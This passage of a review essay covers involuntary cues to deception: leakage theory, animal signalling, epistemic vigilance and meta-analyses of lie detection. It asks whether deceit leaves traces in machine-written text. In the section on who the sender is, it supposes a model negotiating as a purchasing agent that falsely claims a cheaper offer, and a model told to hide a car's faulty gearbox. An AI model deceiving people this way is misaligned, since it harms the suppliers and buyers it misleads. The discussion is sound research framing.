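# Involuntary cues to a sender's intent, and what readers lose when a machine writes the text

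## Leakage, cues and signals, and who the sender of machine-written text is

People judge one another's honesty partly by things the other person did not mean to show. Suppose a tenant phones his landlord and falsely claims that he sent the rent on Monday. His voice shakes involuntarily, and the landlord, hearing it, may ask for a bank receipt. If the tenant types the same lie, the landlord cannot hear his voice but can still read his choice of words, the details he includes and omits, and perhaps an apology that runs too long. The tenant could also ask a language model (a system trained on text that writes by repeatedly choosing a next word or word fragment) for a short, courteous message explaining that he sent the rent on Monday. The landlord would then read the same lie in sentences the tenant did not compose, and those sentences might have been much the same if he had really paid.

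Experiments can test whether any trace of the lie survives in the machine-written message, and whether a model's wording changes when the model itself is the deceiver.

### Cue, signal and leakage

A cue is any feature a receiver can use as information, whether or not it evolved or was meant to inform. The carbon dioxide in a sleeper's breath is a cue to a mosquito. The term "signal" is narrower and covers only features that evolved, or that somebody produced, because of their effect on a receiver, such as a dog's growl. The tenant's sentence about Monday is a signal, while the shake in his voice is a cue of the kind the biologists John Krebs and Richard Dawkins had in mind when they described animals as reading each other's next moves.

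Leakage is behaviour a sender does not control that reveals a state or intent the sender would rather hide. The term comes from the psychologists Ekman and Friesen's *Nonverbal Leakage and Clues to Deception* (1969), which uses it more strictly. There, leakage betrays the withheld information itself, while a "deception clue" shows only that some deception is under way. If a depressed patient acts cheerful to win release from hospital, a flash of misery across the face is leakage in this strict sense. A smile held slightly too long is a deception clue, because the doctor learns that the patient is hiding something but not what. The wider definition above covers both, because a liar also wants to hide the intention to deceive.

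Ekman and Friesen explained leakage in terms of feedback. To suppress or fake a movement, people need to know what that part of the body is doing, and they learn to attend to it partly from other people's reactions. Others watch the face and comment on it, so people monitor their faces closely and become practised at arranging them. Hardly anyone comments on a companion's feet. Ekman and Friesen therefore expected the legs and feet, which are poor at sending messages, to be a good source of leakage, and the face to be the main nonverbal means of deception. But facial muscles move so fast that an expression can begin before the person notices and suppresses it, leaving a "micro" display that untrained observers usually miss. This is why they described the face as "equipped to lie the most and leak the most". These were hypotheses, which they illustrated with material from psychiatric interviews.

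Ekman and Friesen counted the slips of the tongue that interested Freud as verbal leakage, so the idea always covered words as well as bodies. The feedback argument, applied to writing, roughly predicts where any leakage would remain. Writers can reread a draft and delete whatever looks suspicious, so the remaining leakage should be in features they do not monitor, such as how often small, common words recur.

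Crivelli and Fridlund dispute that the face leaks. In *Facial Displays Are Tools for Social Influence*, they argue that facial displays are flexible means of influencing other people rather than fixed read-outs of emotions or intentions. On their account, a smile or a scowl is a signal, and an observer who treats it as a leaked inner state misunderstands its function. This objection concerns only the face and doesn't refute the concept of leakage, but it is a good reason to ask for evidence of leakage in each channel separately, including text.

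### What leakage requires

Apart from the anatomy, the theory requires only that honest and dishonest senders differ in some hidden state, and that this state affects the output in a way the sender does not control.

Either can fail without the other. An honest job applicant may be as frightened as a fraudulent one, so visible fear doesn't distinguish them. This is the long-standing problem with treating nervousness as a sign of lying. A liar ticking a box on a printed form may be terrified, but the fear has almost no way of showing on the paper.

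Speech uses many channels at once, and typing removes most of them. Biologists and linguists call communication through several channels together multimodality. In the blog post *From Animal to Humans*, Bownds (2026) relays the abstract of a forthcoming article by Hex and colleagues, who argue that multimodality is essential to keeping signals honest. Ekman and Friesen's account suggests a possible reason, since attention used to manage the face is not available for the hands. Someone writing a text message has only one channel to manage and can take as long as they like.

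A leak is also useful only if a reader notices it and weighs it sensibly. Liars' messages can differ from honest ones even if no reader notices the difference.

### Who the sender is

With machine-written text it matters a great deal whose state is supposed to leak.

In the tenant's case, a person is the sender and the model is his instrument. He still knows that he did not pay, so the hidden state remains. But his hesitations, phrasing and clumsy over-explaining now go into his request to the model, if they appear at all, and the landlord never sees that request. Some cues may still reach the landlord, because the tenant decides which facts to supply, picks one draft over another and perhaps edits it, and the model may echo the wording of his request. But these choices and echoes leave less room for cues than composing every sentence himself would, and many of them affect what the message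 claims more than how it is worded.

In the other case, the model is the sender. A model acting as a purchasing agent might tell a supplier that it has a cheaper offer in hand when it has none. A model has no muscles or nerves, so the parts of Ekman and Friesen that depend on them do not apply, but the two conditions still can. A model may process a false claim it has grounds to reject differently from a true one, and that difference may or may not affect its choice of words. For a model, "does not control" can reasonably mean that the difference in wording persists even when somebody instructs or trains the model to remove it.

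The cases can overlap. If a firm instructs a model to sell a used car without mentioning its faulty gearbox, the firm intends to deceive and the model has the information it is withholding. A buyer might in principle look for traces of the firm's intent or of the model's withholding, though the two kinds of trace need not resemble each other.

Applying the word "intent" to a machine is contentious. On a thin reading, a model deceives when its output tends to give the reader a false belief and it produces that output because doing so serves a goal set by its instructions or training. On a thicker reading, the model must also represent the claim as false, in some form, while writing it. Some philosophers would require more, such as desires or experience. A model that gives the wrong date for a battle because its training texts had the wrong date is mistaken rather than deceptive on all of these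 readings. Researchers can study leakage without choosing between them, since they need only a state that differs between deceptive and honest runs, and they can try to bring one about by telling the model to conceal something. Krebs and Dawkins similarly used "mind-reading" to mean predicting behaviour from cues, without making any claim about conscious thought on either side.

### Cues to deceit and cues to origin

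A cue to deceit is a feature whose frequency or size differs between lies and truths. A cue to origin is a feature that differs between machine-written and human-written text, whether or not the text is honest. A nurse who has a model tidy up an accurate incident report leaves the same cues to origin as a colleague who has it tidy up a false one. Readers can easily mistake cues to origin for cues to deceit, particularly if they dislike machine prose.

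Researchers have used stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, to look for cues to both an author's traits and deception. *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* (2019) describes the field as using language to infer something non-linguistic about an author, such as identity, gender or age, and separately examines whether deception leaves a stylistic trace of its own. If it did, a program could detect lies in a text without any information about the sender or the facts.

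An early experiment shows how much the two tasks can differ. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, had Grover, a model built to write news, add a one-sentence answer to a question about each of a set of CNN articles. Annotators threw out the nonsensical answers and sorted the rest into true and false. The researchers then trained a detector, also built on Grover, to tell the false answers from the true ones. It got 71% right, compared with 51% for always choosing the more common class. Part of that margin came from length, since false answers tended to be longer, and a simple classifier that used only length reached 56%. On false answers of up to ten words, the detector's accuracy fell to 62%.

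The same detector was much better at identifying whether a human or a machine wrote a text. When the true answers came from human writers and the false ones from the model, it scored 83%. On other test sets it separated machine text from human text with 94 to 95% accuracy, even where the machine had contributed a single sentence to a long human-written article. But when the researchers inverted two statements in *New York Times* articles by adding or deleting a "not" or a "no", the detector scored 53%, close to chance.

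Schuster and colleagues concluded that language models keep a consistent style "regardless of underlying motive". That goes beyond what they tested. Grover received the same kind of request whether its answer turned out true or false, and human annotators decided afterwards which was which. The only motive in the design belonged to the imagined user, who would keep either the false answers or the true ones. The result is therefore fairly persuasive for a person using a model as an instrument, since the model has nothing to leak if it is in the same state both times. It is not evidence about a model instructed to deceive. The systems also date from 2019 and are much weaker than current ones, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

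Machine origin can still be indirect evidence of deceit if liars use models more often than honest people do. If they do so twice as often, learning that a machine wrote a message doubles the odds that it is a lie. If both groups use models equally often, it leaves those odds unchanged.

### Measuring how well lies and truths come apart

Research on deception reports its results in several different units, and a number that sounds impressive in one can be modest in another.

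Percentage correct is the most familiar measure of lie detection and the easiest to misread, because it depends on the share of messages that are true and on the judge's tendency to believe or doubt them. If nine in ten messages are true, a judge who believes all of them will be right 90% of the time without catching any lies.

For a single cue, d is the difference between the average for lies and the average for truths, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual cases scatter around their average. If liars' messages averaged 100 words, honest ones averaged 110, and the standard deviation were 50, d for length would be 0.2 in size, and the two groups would overlap almost completely.

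The measure d′ ("d prime") describes a judge, either a person or a program. It comes from signal detection theory, which treats a judge as reducing all the evidence in a case to one number and answering "lie" when that number passes a threshold. (The theory's "signal" is whatever the judge is trying to detect, here a lie, and is unrelated to the biological sense.) As Landy explains in *Signal Detection Theory*, d′ is the distance between the average of that number for lies and its average for truths, again in standard deviations, and it does not depend on where the judge sets the threshold. Researchers calculate d′ from the share of lies a judge calls lies and the share of truths the judge calls lies. They convert each share to its position on a standard bell curve and subtract the second position from the first. In Landy's worked example, with lies substituted for his signals, a judge catches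 47 of 60 lies and wrongly accuses 21 of 60 truth-tellers. The positions are 0.784 and −0.385, so d′ is about 1.17.

A judge who relied only on one cue with a d of 0.2, and used it perfectly, would have a d′ of 0.2. Four independent cues of that size, combined optimally, would give a d′ of 0.4. People who overlook the cues or take them to mean the opposite do worse than the cues allow.

Converting d′ into accuracy takes a function written Φ (the Greek letter phi). Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the point z, counted in standard deviations from the middle. Φ(0) is 0.5, since half the curve lies below its middle, and Φ(1) is about 0.84. Assume that the evidence follows a bell curve for lies and another of equal width for truths, and that the judge is unbiased, with the threshold exactly halfway between the two averages. Each average is then d′/2 from the threshold,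 and the accuracy for one message at a time is

Φ(d′/2).

If the judge instead sees a lie and a truth side by side and has to pick the liar, the best policy is to choose the message with the stronger evidence of lying. The gap between the two readings averages d′, but both readings are noisy and their variances add, so the gap has a standard deviation of √2. The accuracy is

Φ(d′/√2).

For d′ = 0.2, the first formula gives Φ(0.1), about 54%, which is also what people typically score in laboratory tests of lie detection. The second gives Φ(0.141), about 56%. The judge is equally sensitive in both tasks but scores higher in the second because comparing two messages is easier than judging one alone.

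| d′ | Accuracy on one message | Accuracy on a pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 54% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 64% |
| 1 | 69% | 76% |
| 2 | 84% | 92% |

These figures can mask bias. A judge with the same d′ of 0.2 who leans towards belief, and labels only 30% of true messages as lies, catches about 37% of lies, compared with 54% for an unbiased judge. Yet if lies and truths are equally common, the biased judge's overall accuracy is still about 54%. Researchers call this leaning truth bias, the tendency to judge messages true more often than the evidence warrants.

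AUC, the usual measure for automatic detectors, is the chance that a detector ranks a random lie as more suspicious than a random truth. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Landy shows that AUC equals the accuracy of an ideal judge on pairs, so under the same assumptions the last column of the table also gives AUC, with 56% read as 0.56. Because AUC averages over every possible threshold, it can overstate how well a detector works at a strict one. At a d′ of 2 the AUC is 0.92, but at a threshold that falsely accuses only 1% of honest senders, the detector catches about 37% of the lies.

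## Evolutionary theory of reading cues a sender cannot control

Biologists of the mid-twentieth century mostly assumed that animals display to inform one another. Niko Tinbergen, a founder of ethology (the study of animal behaviour in its natural setting), defined communication as an exchange that promotes the welfare of the species. On that view, an honest display of fear or anger needs no special explanation. *The biological literature*, a thesis chapter on animal signalling, recounts how biologists dropped this assumption in the 1960s and 1970s as they came to see selection as acting mainly on individuals and their genes. On the newer view, an animal that harms itself by revealing its intentions to a rival should leave fewer offspring than one that does not reveal them.

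In 1978, Dawkins and Krebs proposed that a signal is a way for one animal to get another animal's muscles to do its work. A male frog, for example, sits still and croaks, and the females travel to him. Critics complained that this made receivers passive. Krebs and Dawkins replied in *Animal signals* (1984) by giving receivers an active role as mind-readers.

### From bared teeth to bluff

When two dogs compete for a bone, each has to uncover its teeth before it can bite, so bared teeth precede bites fairly regularly. At this stage the movement is only a cue, because selection has not shaped it to inform other animals. Ethologists called this kind of opening move an intention movement.

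The second dog can use this pattern. If it backs off when it sees teeth, it loses the bone but avoids the wound. Dogs that respond this way will tend to leave more descendants than dogs that wait for the bite.

The first dog now does better to keep its lips closed until the last moment if it wants to injure its rival. If it only wants the bone, it does better to show its teeth early, even when it is too weak or too timid to fight. Baring the teeth has then become a signal, because the dog does it for its effect on the rival. The bluff works only because the rival is paying attention. As Krebs and Dawkins put it, a receiver that mind-reads gives the manipulator "a key with which he can unlock the other's nervous system". They thought mind-reading was a common but not necessary forerunner of manipulation.

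Selection then favours dogs that are harder to fool, which in turn favours better bluffs, and Krebs and Dawkins expected an arms race. How much bluffing receivers tolerate depends on the stakes. Suppose a bite does ten times as much harm as the bone does good, and a dog that stands its ground always keeps the bone. Leaving is better as long as more than one display in ten would end in a bite, so almost nine in ten could be bluffs and the dog should still leave. The anglerfish benefits from similar odds. Its lure looks like a worm, and small fish keep approaching worm-like things because real worms far outnumber lures.

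Hurd (2010), in *Honest Signaling*, compares such a receiver to someone in a city where 5% of the $20 bills are counterfeit, who accepts every bill but treats it as worth only $19. It is debatable whether that person is being deceived. A leakage cue can likewise stay useful to receivers long after some senders have learned to fake it.

Direct evidence for the whole sequence is thin, because most signals evolved unobserved. *The evolution of behavioral cues and signaling in displaced communication* comes close to demonstrating it in evolving agents that foraged from a nest. The study found that the timing of an agent's return to the nest began as an unselected cue to the location of food, that other agents came to respond to it, and that selection then turned it into a signal. Among living animals, *Divergent Receiver Responses to Components of Multimodal Signals* suggests that certain frogs'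 habit of waving a hind foot at rivals derives from kicking them off rocks, but adds that a formal test would require comparing related species. It can also be hard to tell a cue from a signal. A spitting cobra tends to raise the front of its body before it spits, and *Motion*, a review of how animals use movement, notes that the posture could be a threat or simply necessary for spitting.

### How far selection removes information about intent

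If receivers exploit cues to intent, animals in conflict should evolve to hide their intentions. John Maynard Smith's model of two dung flies competing for a dunghill shows why. The flies cannot hurt each other, so whichever waits longer wins, but both lose time by waiting. A fly that rubbed its antennae together just before giving up would give its rival a reason to wait a little longer. The stable strategy is to wait for a random time, with the chance of quitting in the next moment always the same, so that the rival learns nothing about when the fly will leave, however long it watches.

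In 1979 Peter Caryl reanalysed other researchers' records of threat displays in birds to see whether the displays hid a bird's intention to attack. Few if any displays preceded an attack more than half the time. Some did predict that the bird would flee, which fits the theory, since a bird that has decided to leave can avoid an attack by showing it. Robert Hinde objected that a threat may be conditional. If a display means "I will fight back if you attack", and the opponent withdraws, the absence of an attack doesn't show that the threat was empty. According to Hurd, reviewers in the early 2000s found that threat displays predict escalation consistently but weakly. So selection appears to have reduced the information about intent in these displays without eliminating it. Because this evidence concerns displays, it bears only indirectly on what an animal reveals by accident.

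A formal model in *Co-operative and competitive signalling*, a later chapter of the same thesis, gives a stricter result. One player knows a hidden fact, for instance that it has found food, and can send a signal at a cost c. The other player sees only whether a signal came, and can respond at a cost r. If there really is food, a response is worth S to the sender and R to the receiver. Honest signalling met with trust is stable when

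S > c > 0 and R > r > 0.

A sender that has found food and keeps quiet saves c but forgoes S, so it benefits from signalling only if S exceeds c. Signalling without food wastes c. The receiver benefits from responding to a signal only if R exceeds r, and responding to silence wastes r. Both S and R must therefore be positive, so the game has no stable communication when one party gains from the response and the other loses. Simulations that started with honest populations of 100 players and ran for 500 generations, over a range of payoffs, agreed with the algebra.

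Krebs and Dawkins had predicted low-effort "conspiratorial whispers" between animals with shared interests and increasingly extravagant displays between rivals. The simple game cannot produce the escalating displays, because the sender always loses the same amount by signaling. The game also assumes that the sender loses nothing by staying silent. An animal that leaks information either cannot stay silent or loses something by doing so, so the result for signals does not carry over to leakage.

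### Why any leakage should persist

Mechanics explains why a sender can't control some cues. A dog can delay baring its teeth but can't bite with its mouth closed. Hurd uses a mouse that an owl hears rustling in the grass as an example of information that is not a signal, because it harms the animal that gives it away. Physical constraints also keep some signals honest. A large toad croaks more deeply than a small one because of the physics of sound, so its croak is a guide to its size. Maynard Smith pointed out that intentions are different, since a message about motivation is easy to send whether or not it is true.

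Graziano (2022), in *The origin of smiling, laughing, and crying*, proposes that some involuntary cues persist because suppressing them would be dangerous. When something startles a monkey or a person, the muscles around the eyes can begin to contract within 5 milliseconds. The cheeks bunch up, the shoulders rise to cover the neck and the arms come in over the abdomen. Slower reflexes, starting at around 30 milliseconds, shield whichever part of the body is under threat. An animal that suppressed these movements to look brave might lose an eye. But anyone nearby can see the movements, and their size depends on the animal's state. A calm person may barely tighten the skin around the eyes, while the same noise makes an anxious person flinch with the face and body.

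Graziano then explains the flinch in much the same way as the dog's teeth. When a monkey looms over a lower-ranking one, the weaker monkey cringes. A big cringe indicates that it is unlikely to fight, so the aggressor can avoid the effort and risk of attacking, and selection favors monkeys that hold back when they see one. The weaker monkey then benefits from producing an exaggerated, longer-lasting imitation of the cringe whenever it wants the aggressor to stop. Graziano argues that the human smile began this way, and perhaps laughter and crying too.

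The account of smiling draws on a widely accepted view that the smile evolved from a submissive display. Graziano calls his account of laughter speculative and presents his account of crying as one scenario among several. Much of the evidence is resemblance. Crying and flinching both pucker the eyes, lift the upper lip and hunch the shoulders, but resemblance alone cannot show that one evolved from the other. Even if the theory is correct, it would not provide a way to detect lies, because a flinch reveals stress or fear of a blow, which honest people also feel.

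In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank offered a quite different reason, that leaking can benefit the person who leaks. Suppose two strangers are thinking of opening a restaurant together, and each will have chances to cheat the other without being caught. If both are purely calculating, each should expect to be cheated, so the restaurant never opens. Someone who would feel wretched with guilt after cheating is a better partner, but gains nothing from this unless others can recognise it beforehand. If guilt and sympathy show in the face or voice and are hard to fake, people who feel them receive offers that purely calculating people do not. The emotion works as a commitment device because it makes a promise painful to break, and therefore credible.

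Frank's argument allows for imperfect cues. If everyone were honest, nobody would bother to inspect potential partners, and cheats would prosper. As cheats multiplied, inspection would become worthwhile again. He therefore expected a mixture of honest and dishonest people, with cues reliable enough to be worth some effort to read.

Knight (1998), in *Ritual/Speech Coevolution*, makes a similar argument about apes. Chimpanzees have little voluntary control over their calls, and one that finds food struggles to keep quiet. Knight suggests that this apparent defect keeps the calls believable, and that primates trust cues to the extent that the information in them looks unintended.

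Neither argument explains very well why fakers do not take over. Credible calls may be useful to chimpanzees as a group, but a chimpanzee that could call at will could exploit the others' trust, and its offspring would inherit the ability. A swindler who could blush on demand would have a similar advantage. Part of Frank's answer was that such cues arose for other purposes, so senders did not control them at first. That explains how the cues arose better than why they survived. Experiments can at least test his premise that strangers can tell who will cooperate.

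Robert Trivers suggested in 1976 that if others can spot a conscious liar, selection might hide the cues by favoring people who believe their own lies. William von Hippel and Trivers developed the idea in *The Evolution and Psychology of Self-Deception* (2011). A conscious liar may be nervous, may overcontrol his movements to hide it, and has to keep two versions of events in mind. A sincere believer has none of these problems, so his voice doesn't give him away. Self-deception has long been puzzling because it seems to require holding the truth and the falsehood in mind at once, but a person can deceive himself by avoiding the truth in the first place. For example, a man selling his house can avoid having the roof inspected and then sincerely tell buyers that he knows of nothing wrong with it.

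This theory explains why leakage might be scarce, so it is in tension with the previous two. It also has to account for the harms of self-deception, since an owner who believes his bad roof is sound still has to live under it until he sells. Self-serving beliefs could have other sources, such as the comfort they bring. The theory also requires people to detect lies well enough to make self-deception worthwhile, but in laboratory tests they do only slightly better than chance. Von Hippel and Trivers replied that those tests underestimate detection in ordinary life, because they involve strangers who tell unimportant lies and can't be questioned. That may be right, but detection in ordinary life could be better because people know the facts or the person, and sincere belief would be little protection against such knowledge.

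### Faces as read-outs and faces as tools

Frank's account in particular depends on feelings showing on the face whether or not the person wants them to. Alan Fridlund, who once wrote papers with Ekman, came to reject that premise. In *The Behavioral Ecology View of Facial Displays, 25 Years Later* (2015), he writes that a "sad face" recruits help and an "anger face" deters, whatever the person feels. His sources include Krebs and Dawkins. In his view, receivers learn which displays come before which actions, senders learn to use those displays, and receivers become sceptical.

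An obvious difficulty is that people make faces when they are alone. Fridlund answered with experiments in which solitary participants' smiling depended on whether they believed a friend was taking part elsewhere. Ekman and a colleague dismissed this work for not separating other smiles from "Duchenne" smiles, which tighten the muscle around the eye and which they took to be the genuine ones. Ekman later allowed that people may follow social rules about expression even in private. Fridlund considers this a damaging concession, because Ekman had earlier treated faces made in private as free of such rules and used them as evidence of universal expressions. Other researchers have since found that people can make Duchenne smiles deliberately, and that company affects those smiles at least as much as other kinds.

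Crivelli and Fridlund add evidence from the Trobriand Islands of Papua New Guinea, where people read the wide-eyed "gasping face" as a threat, although psychologists in the Ekman tradition call it the face of fear. Crivelli and Fridlund also cite a poll in which 80% of prominent emotion researchers supported universal expressions of emotion, which puts the two of them in the minority on that point.

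Fridlund interprets what Ekman called leakage as a momentary conflict of intentions. A guest who wants to please his host and also wants to go home may show signs of both. On this view less can leak, because there is no true feeling behind a mask, but the host can still learn that the guest wants to go home, which the guest would rather hide. The audience experiments show that facial expressions change with real or imagined company, but not that people fully control them.

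Fridlund's view does change what a receiver should look for. A used-car salesman may smile with real pleasure while he cheats every customer, so the buyer should consider whether smiles like his have gone with fair treatment in the past, rather than whether he is happy. Fridlund describes trust as a moving average of past dealings, which the receiver keeps updating.

### Checking the claim and the source

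In *Epistemic vigilance*, a paper spanning philosophy and cognitive science, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) claim that humans have mental mechanisms that protect them from misinformation, so that listening to others remains worthwhile on the whole. They argue that other people's interests and dishonesty are a greater danger in communication than their incompetence. Hugo Mercier, one of the co-authors, describes how people guard against being misled in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). They compare a claim with what they already believe, weigh the arguments for it, ask what the speaker stands to gain, and remember who has misled them before. Mercier gives little weight to nonverbal signs of lying, which he considers unreliable.

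Suppose a taxi driver outside a station tells a traveller that the last bus has gone. The driver may look entirely relaxed, but the traveller knows the driver profits from being believed. The traveller can also check the timetable or ask someone at the stop.

Some of this vigilance is older than language. Vervet monkeys give alarm calls for particular predators and occasionally use them to deceive one another. Knight reports that a vervet that hears an alarm scans the horizon, apparently looking for further evidence. In *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception*, Mascaro and Sperber (2009) found that three-year-old children preferred the word of a benevolent informant to that of a malevolent one, but children didn't understand until about four that a statement from someone described as a liar was false. The experimenters told the children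 about the informants' characters, so the study doesn't show how well children work them out for themselves.

According to Big Think, the philosopher Joseph Shieber accepts that people are vigilant but doubts that their vigilance is epistemic, because they are so poor at telling truth from falsehood. That would be a serious problem if vigilance meant watching the speaker, but if it means checking claims and motives, an experiment that prevents checking doesn't test it fairly. Shieber's objection still applies to any suggestion that people are good judges of claims they can't check.

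The philosopher Kourken Michaelian questioned whether vigilance does much to keep human communication reliable. Sperber (2013), in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, answered that speakers are honest largely because they expect hearers to check what they say. If so, counting the lies that people catch would understate the effect of vigilance, because it would miss the lies that vigilance deterred. But deterrence through reputation depends on people meeting again, and Knight observes that in a large, open population a deceiver could in principle move from one victim to the next.

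### What each account implies when demeanour disappears

Now suppose the traveller gets the same claim about the bus in a written message, with no face or voice to read. Each theory has implications for this case, although the theorists did not use it to compare their theories.

If Krebs and Dawkins are right, the reader has lost early warning of what the sender will do, and bluffing has become easier. Their theory predicts that readers will discount claims that are easy to make when they come from people with conflicting interests, and will search the writing for whatever cues remain. Friends with common interests should manage almost as well as before. The sender can no longer move the reader with a smile or a sob, and none of the flinches and cringes in Graziano's theory reach the reader.

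If Frank is right, losing involuntary cues should do the most damage in one-off dealings between strangers, where feeling was supposed to take the place of a contract. People should therefore want to meet before going into business together, or else ask for a deposit. Self-deception should lose much of its advantage, because a deliberate liar has no tremor to hide in writing and should persuade about as well as someone who believes the same falsehood. The believer's sincerity might still earn some forgiveness if the truth came out.

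Fridlund's view implies that people lose a means of negotiating but keep what they have learned about a sender's reliability, provided they know who is writing. Epistemic vigilance implies the smallest loss, because readers can still check the timetable and consider the taxi firm's interest in the answer. Readers should have trouble when the writing conceals who the sender is and what the sender wants, or when nobody can check the claim.

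The accounts differ most sharply on whether people judge honesty by reading the person or by checking the claim. An experimenter could test this by taking away one source of information at a time. If people become much less accurate when they lose the face and voice but keep their background knowledge, demeanour was helping them judge honesty. If they become less accurate only when they lose the background knowledge, the vigilance account is closer to the truth.

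## Laboratory tests of how well people tell lies from truths

Since the 1940s, psychologists have tested how well people judge honesty when they have little to go on except the sender's behaviour and words. The experimenters let people watch, hear or read a stranger, but withhold most of the background knowledge that would help them check what the stranger says.

### The standard experiment

Researchers usually ask volunteers to lie or tell the truth, for instance about their opinions or an event they have just witnessed. Other volunteers then decide whether each statement is a lie. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 documents, about a third of them unpublished, in which 24,483 judges assessed 4,435 senders. In a typical study, 41 judges each watched 16 strangers speak for a little under a minute. Most of the judges were students. The review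 left out studies in which the judges had special training, used a polygraph or already knew the senders.

The judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They correctly classified 47% of the lies and 61% of the truths.

This result is stable across studies. Half of the samples that Bond and DePaulo collected had an average accuracy between 50% and 58%. The highest average was 73% and the lowest was 31%, but averages based on few judgments varied most, as chance would predict. In one study with more than 10,000 judgments, accuracy was 54.3%. Researchers occasionally report a rate of about 70% as a breakthrough, but Bond and DePaulo think random variation is the most likely explanation.

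### What 54% is worth

The judges classified 47% of the lies and 39% of the truths as lies, which gives a d′ of about 0.20, or 0.23 from the unrounded rates. Bond and DePaulo calculated d′ separately for each of 207 samples and got an average of 0.24.

In the same article, Bond and DePaulo also express the judges' ability as a d of about 0.40, which is larger than about 60% of the effects that social psychologists study. This makes the ability look much more impressive than the accuracy percentage does, because they mostly calculated d by dividing the judges' advantage over chance by the spread between judges' average scores. A judge's average over many messages varies much less than a single verdict, so the same few percentage points look bigger. Very roughly, each 0.1 of d corresponds to one percentage point of accuracy. The 0.40 is good evidence that people as a group do better than chance,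 but it doesn't help somebody who has one message to assess.

Outside the laboratory, the value of a verdict also depends on how common lies are. Suppose an average judge reads 1,000 messages, of which 100 are lies. At the rates above, the judge will correctly call 47 of the lies "lies" and wrongly call 351 of the 900 truths "lies". Of these 398 accusations, about 12% are correct. A verdict of "lie" therefore raises the chance that a message is a lie from 10% to only about 12%, and a verdict of "true" lowers it to about 9%. These figures are calculated from the average rates, not measured in an experiment, and they assume that judges would be just as suspicious where lies were rare.

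### Seeing, hearing and reading

In the 50 studies Bond and DePaulo found that varied the medium, judges who watched silent video were less accurate than judges who had the sound. Across the whole literature, accuracy was 50.5% for silent video, 53% for sound alone and 54% for the two together. Adding the picture to the sound made no significant difference in the controlled comparisons, though it should have helped if demeanour gave liars away.

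Ekman and Friesen expected liars to control their faces well but give themselves away with their bodies. As they predicted, judges who saw only a face could hardly tell lies from truths, but judges who saw only a body did no better. Judges saw the body alone in only nine samples, so Bond and DePaulo regard the prediction about the body as largely untested.

Across ten comparisons, people who read transcripts told lies from truths better than people who watched silent video, by 0.28 on the flattering scale. Readers also did about as well as people who heard the speaker or both saw and heard him, with no statistically significant difference. The judges therefore seem to have got most of the information they could use from the words alone. This suggests that readers lose little when a conversation moves into text, at least among strangers.

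A transcript of speech differs from a letter, though, because the sender can plan and revise a letter. In 24 comparisons, judges found planned lies slightly harder to detect than unplanned ones. Readers may also be more suspicious without being better at spotting lies. In five comparisons, judges believed transcripts less often than they believed the same kind of statement with sound and picture.

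Familiarity with the sender helps a little. Judges who had some prior exposure to the person were about 56% accurate, compared with 52% for judges who had none. Almost nothing improves accuracy by more than a few points in these experiments.

### Weak cues or poor judges

A popular explanation for the low scores is that people look for the wrong things. A survey in 58 countries asked people how they could tell that somebody was lying, and in 51 of the countries the most common answer was that liars avoid eye contact. *Cues to deception* (DePaulo et al., 2003) combined 1,338 estimates of 158 possible cues and found zero correlation between eye contact and lying.

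Some of the other cues did a little better. Liars were less forthcoming and more tense than honest people. Their stories were less compelling and had fewer of the ordinary imperfections of true accounts. But many behaviours had little or no discernible connection with lying. In *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, Hartwig and Bond (2011) converted the results for 57 of the cues into correlations. These averaged .09, ignoring direction, which corresponds to a d of about 0.18. A judge who used one such cue perfectly would be right about 54% of the time. The number of details in a statement is one of the better cues, with a correlation of −.20, or a d of about 0.4 in size.

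Even these figures may be too high. In *Lessons From Pinocchio*, Luke (2019) examined data from studies of cues and simulated the research process by computer. He concluded that many reported effects may be greatly inflated, because journals favour positive results, studies are small and researchers have estimated the effects of many cues only a few times.

Suppose a cue has a true d of 0.1 and each study compares 20 liars with 20 honest people. The observed d must then reach about 0.64 to be statistically significant. If only significant results are published, every published estimate will be at least six times the true d in magnitude, and a few will point in the wrong direction.

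Hartwig and Bond used four meta-analyses to find out whether people are poor at detecting lies mainly because the cues are weak or because they rely on the wrong ones. They first examined what sways judges, rather than what people say in surveys. Across 153 samples of senders, judges tended to disbelieve people who appeared incompetent (a correlation of .59) or ambivalent (.49). Avoiding eye contact mattered much less. People apparently have little insight into how they make these judgements.

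Hartwig and Bond then compared the cues that sway judges with the cues that accompany lying. The two sets overlapped substantially. Across 57 cues, the correlation between a cue's link to lying and its link to being disbelieved was .59. Judges overreacted to the cues, which were on average almost three times as strongly related to their verdicts as to actual lying. But Hartwig and Bond found no cue that judges reliably took as a sign of lying when it was a sign of honesty, or the reverse. In 25 samples where researchers had measured both links on the same senders, the correlation was higher, at .72, although it varied widely across samples.

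The last of the four analyses used the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik devised to study how people make judgements from uncertain cues. In this model, accuracy is the correlation between whether people are lying and whether judges think they are. Under certain assumptions, it equals three other numbers multiplied together:

.21 = .36 × .63 × .93

The .36 measures how well a statistical combination of the cues predicts lying. The .63 measures how well such a combination predicts the judges' verdicts, so it reflects how consistently judges use the cues. The .93 measures how closely the two sets of predictions agree, and it would be low if judges relied on the wrong cues.

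Only the lowest of the three numbers depends on the liars. In 249 studies of other kinds of judgement, the cues predicted the right answer with an average correlation of .80, but a judge of lies who used the available cues perfectly and consistently would reach an accuracy correlation of only .36. By the formulas given earlier, that is a d′ of about 0.77, or about 65% correct when half the messages are lies. If Luke is right about inflated effects, the true ceiling may be lower.

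The evidence that people use cues almost flawlessly is not as good as the evidence that cues are weak. Hartwig and Bond calculated the .93 by division rather than measuring it, using an accuracy figure from the 2006 review and the other two numbers from different sets of studies. That accuracy figure is the d of 0.40 expressed as a correlation, so its unit makes accuracy look higher in the same way. Hartwig and Bond also had to assume that the errors in the two sets of predictions were unrelated. Under a more realistic assumption, they put the agreement between .73 and .86.

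Bond and DePaulo suggest that lying may leave so little trace because people have a double standard. People picture other liars as ashamed and tormented, but readily excuse their own lies and so may feel no torment that could show. Bond and DePaulo start from this idea and do not claim to have tested it. Hartwig and Bond point out that people get plenty of practice at lying, and that an honest person who wants to be believed faces much the same task as a liar, since both try to make a good impression.

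### Gifted judges, professionals and training

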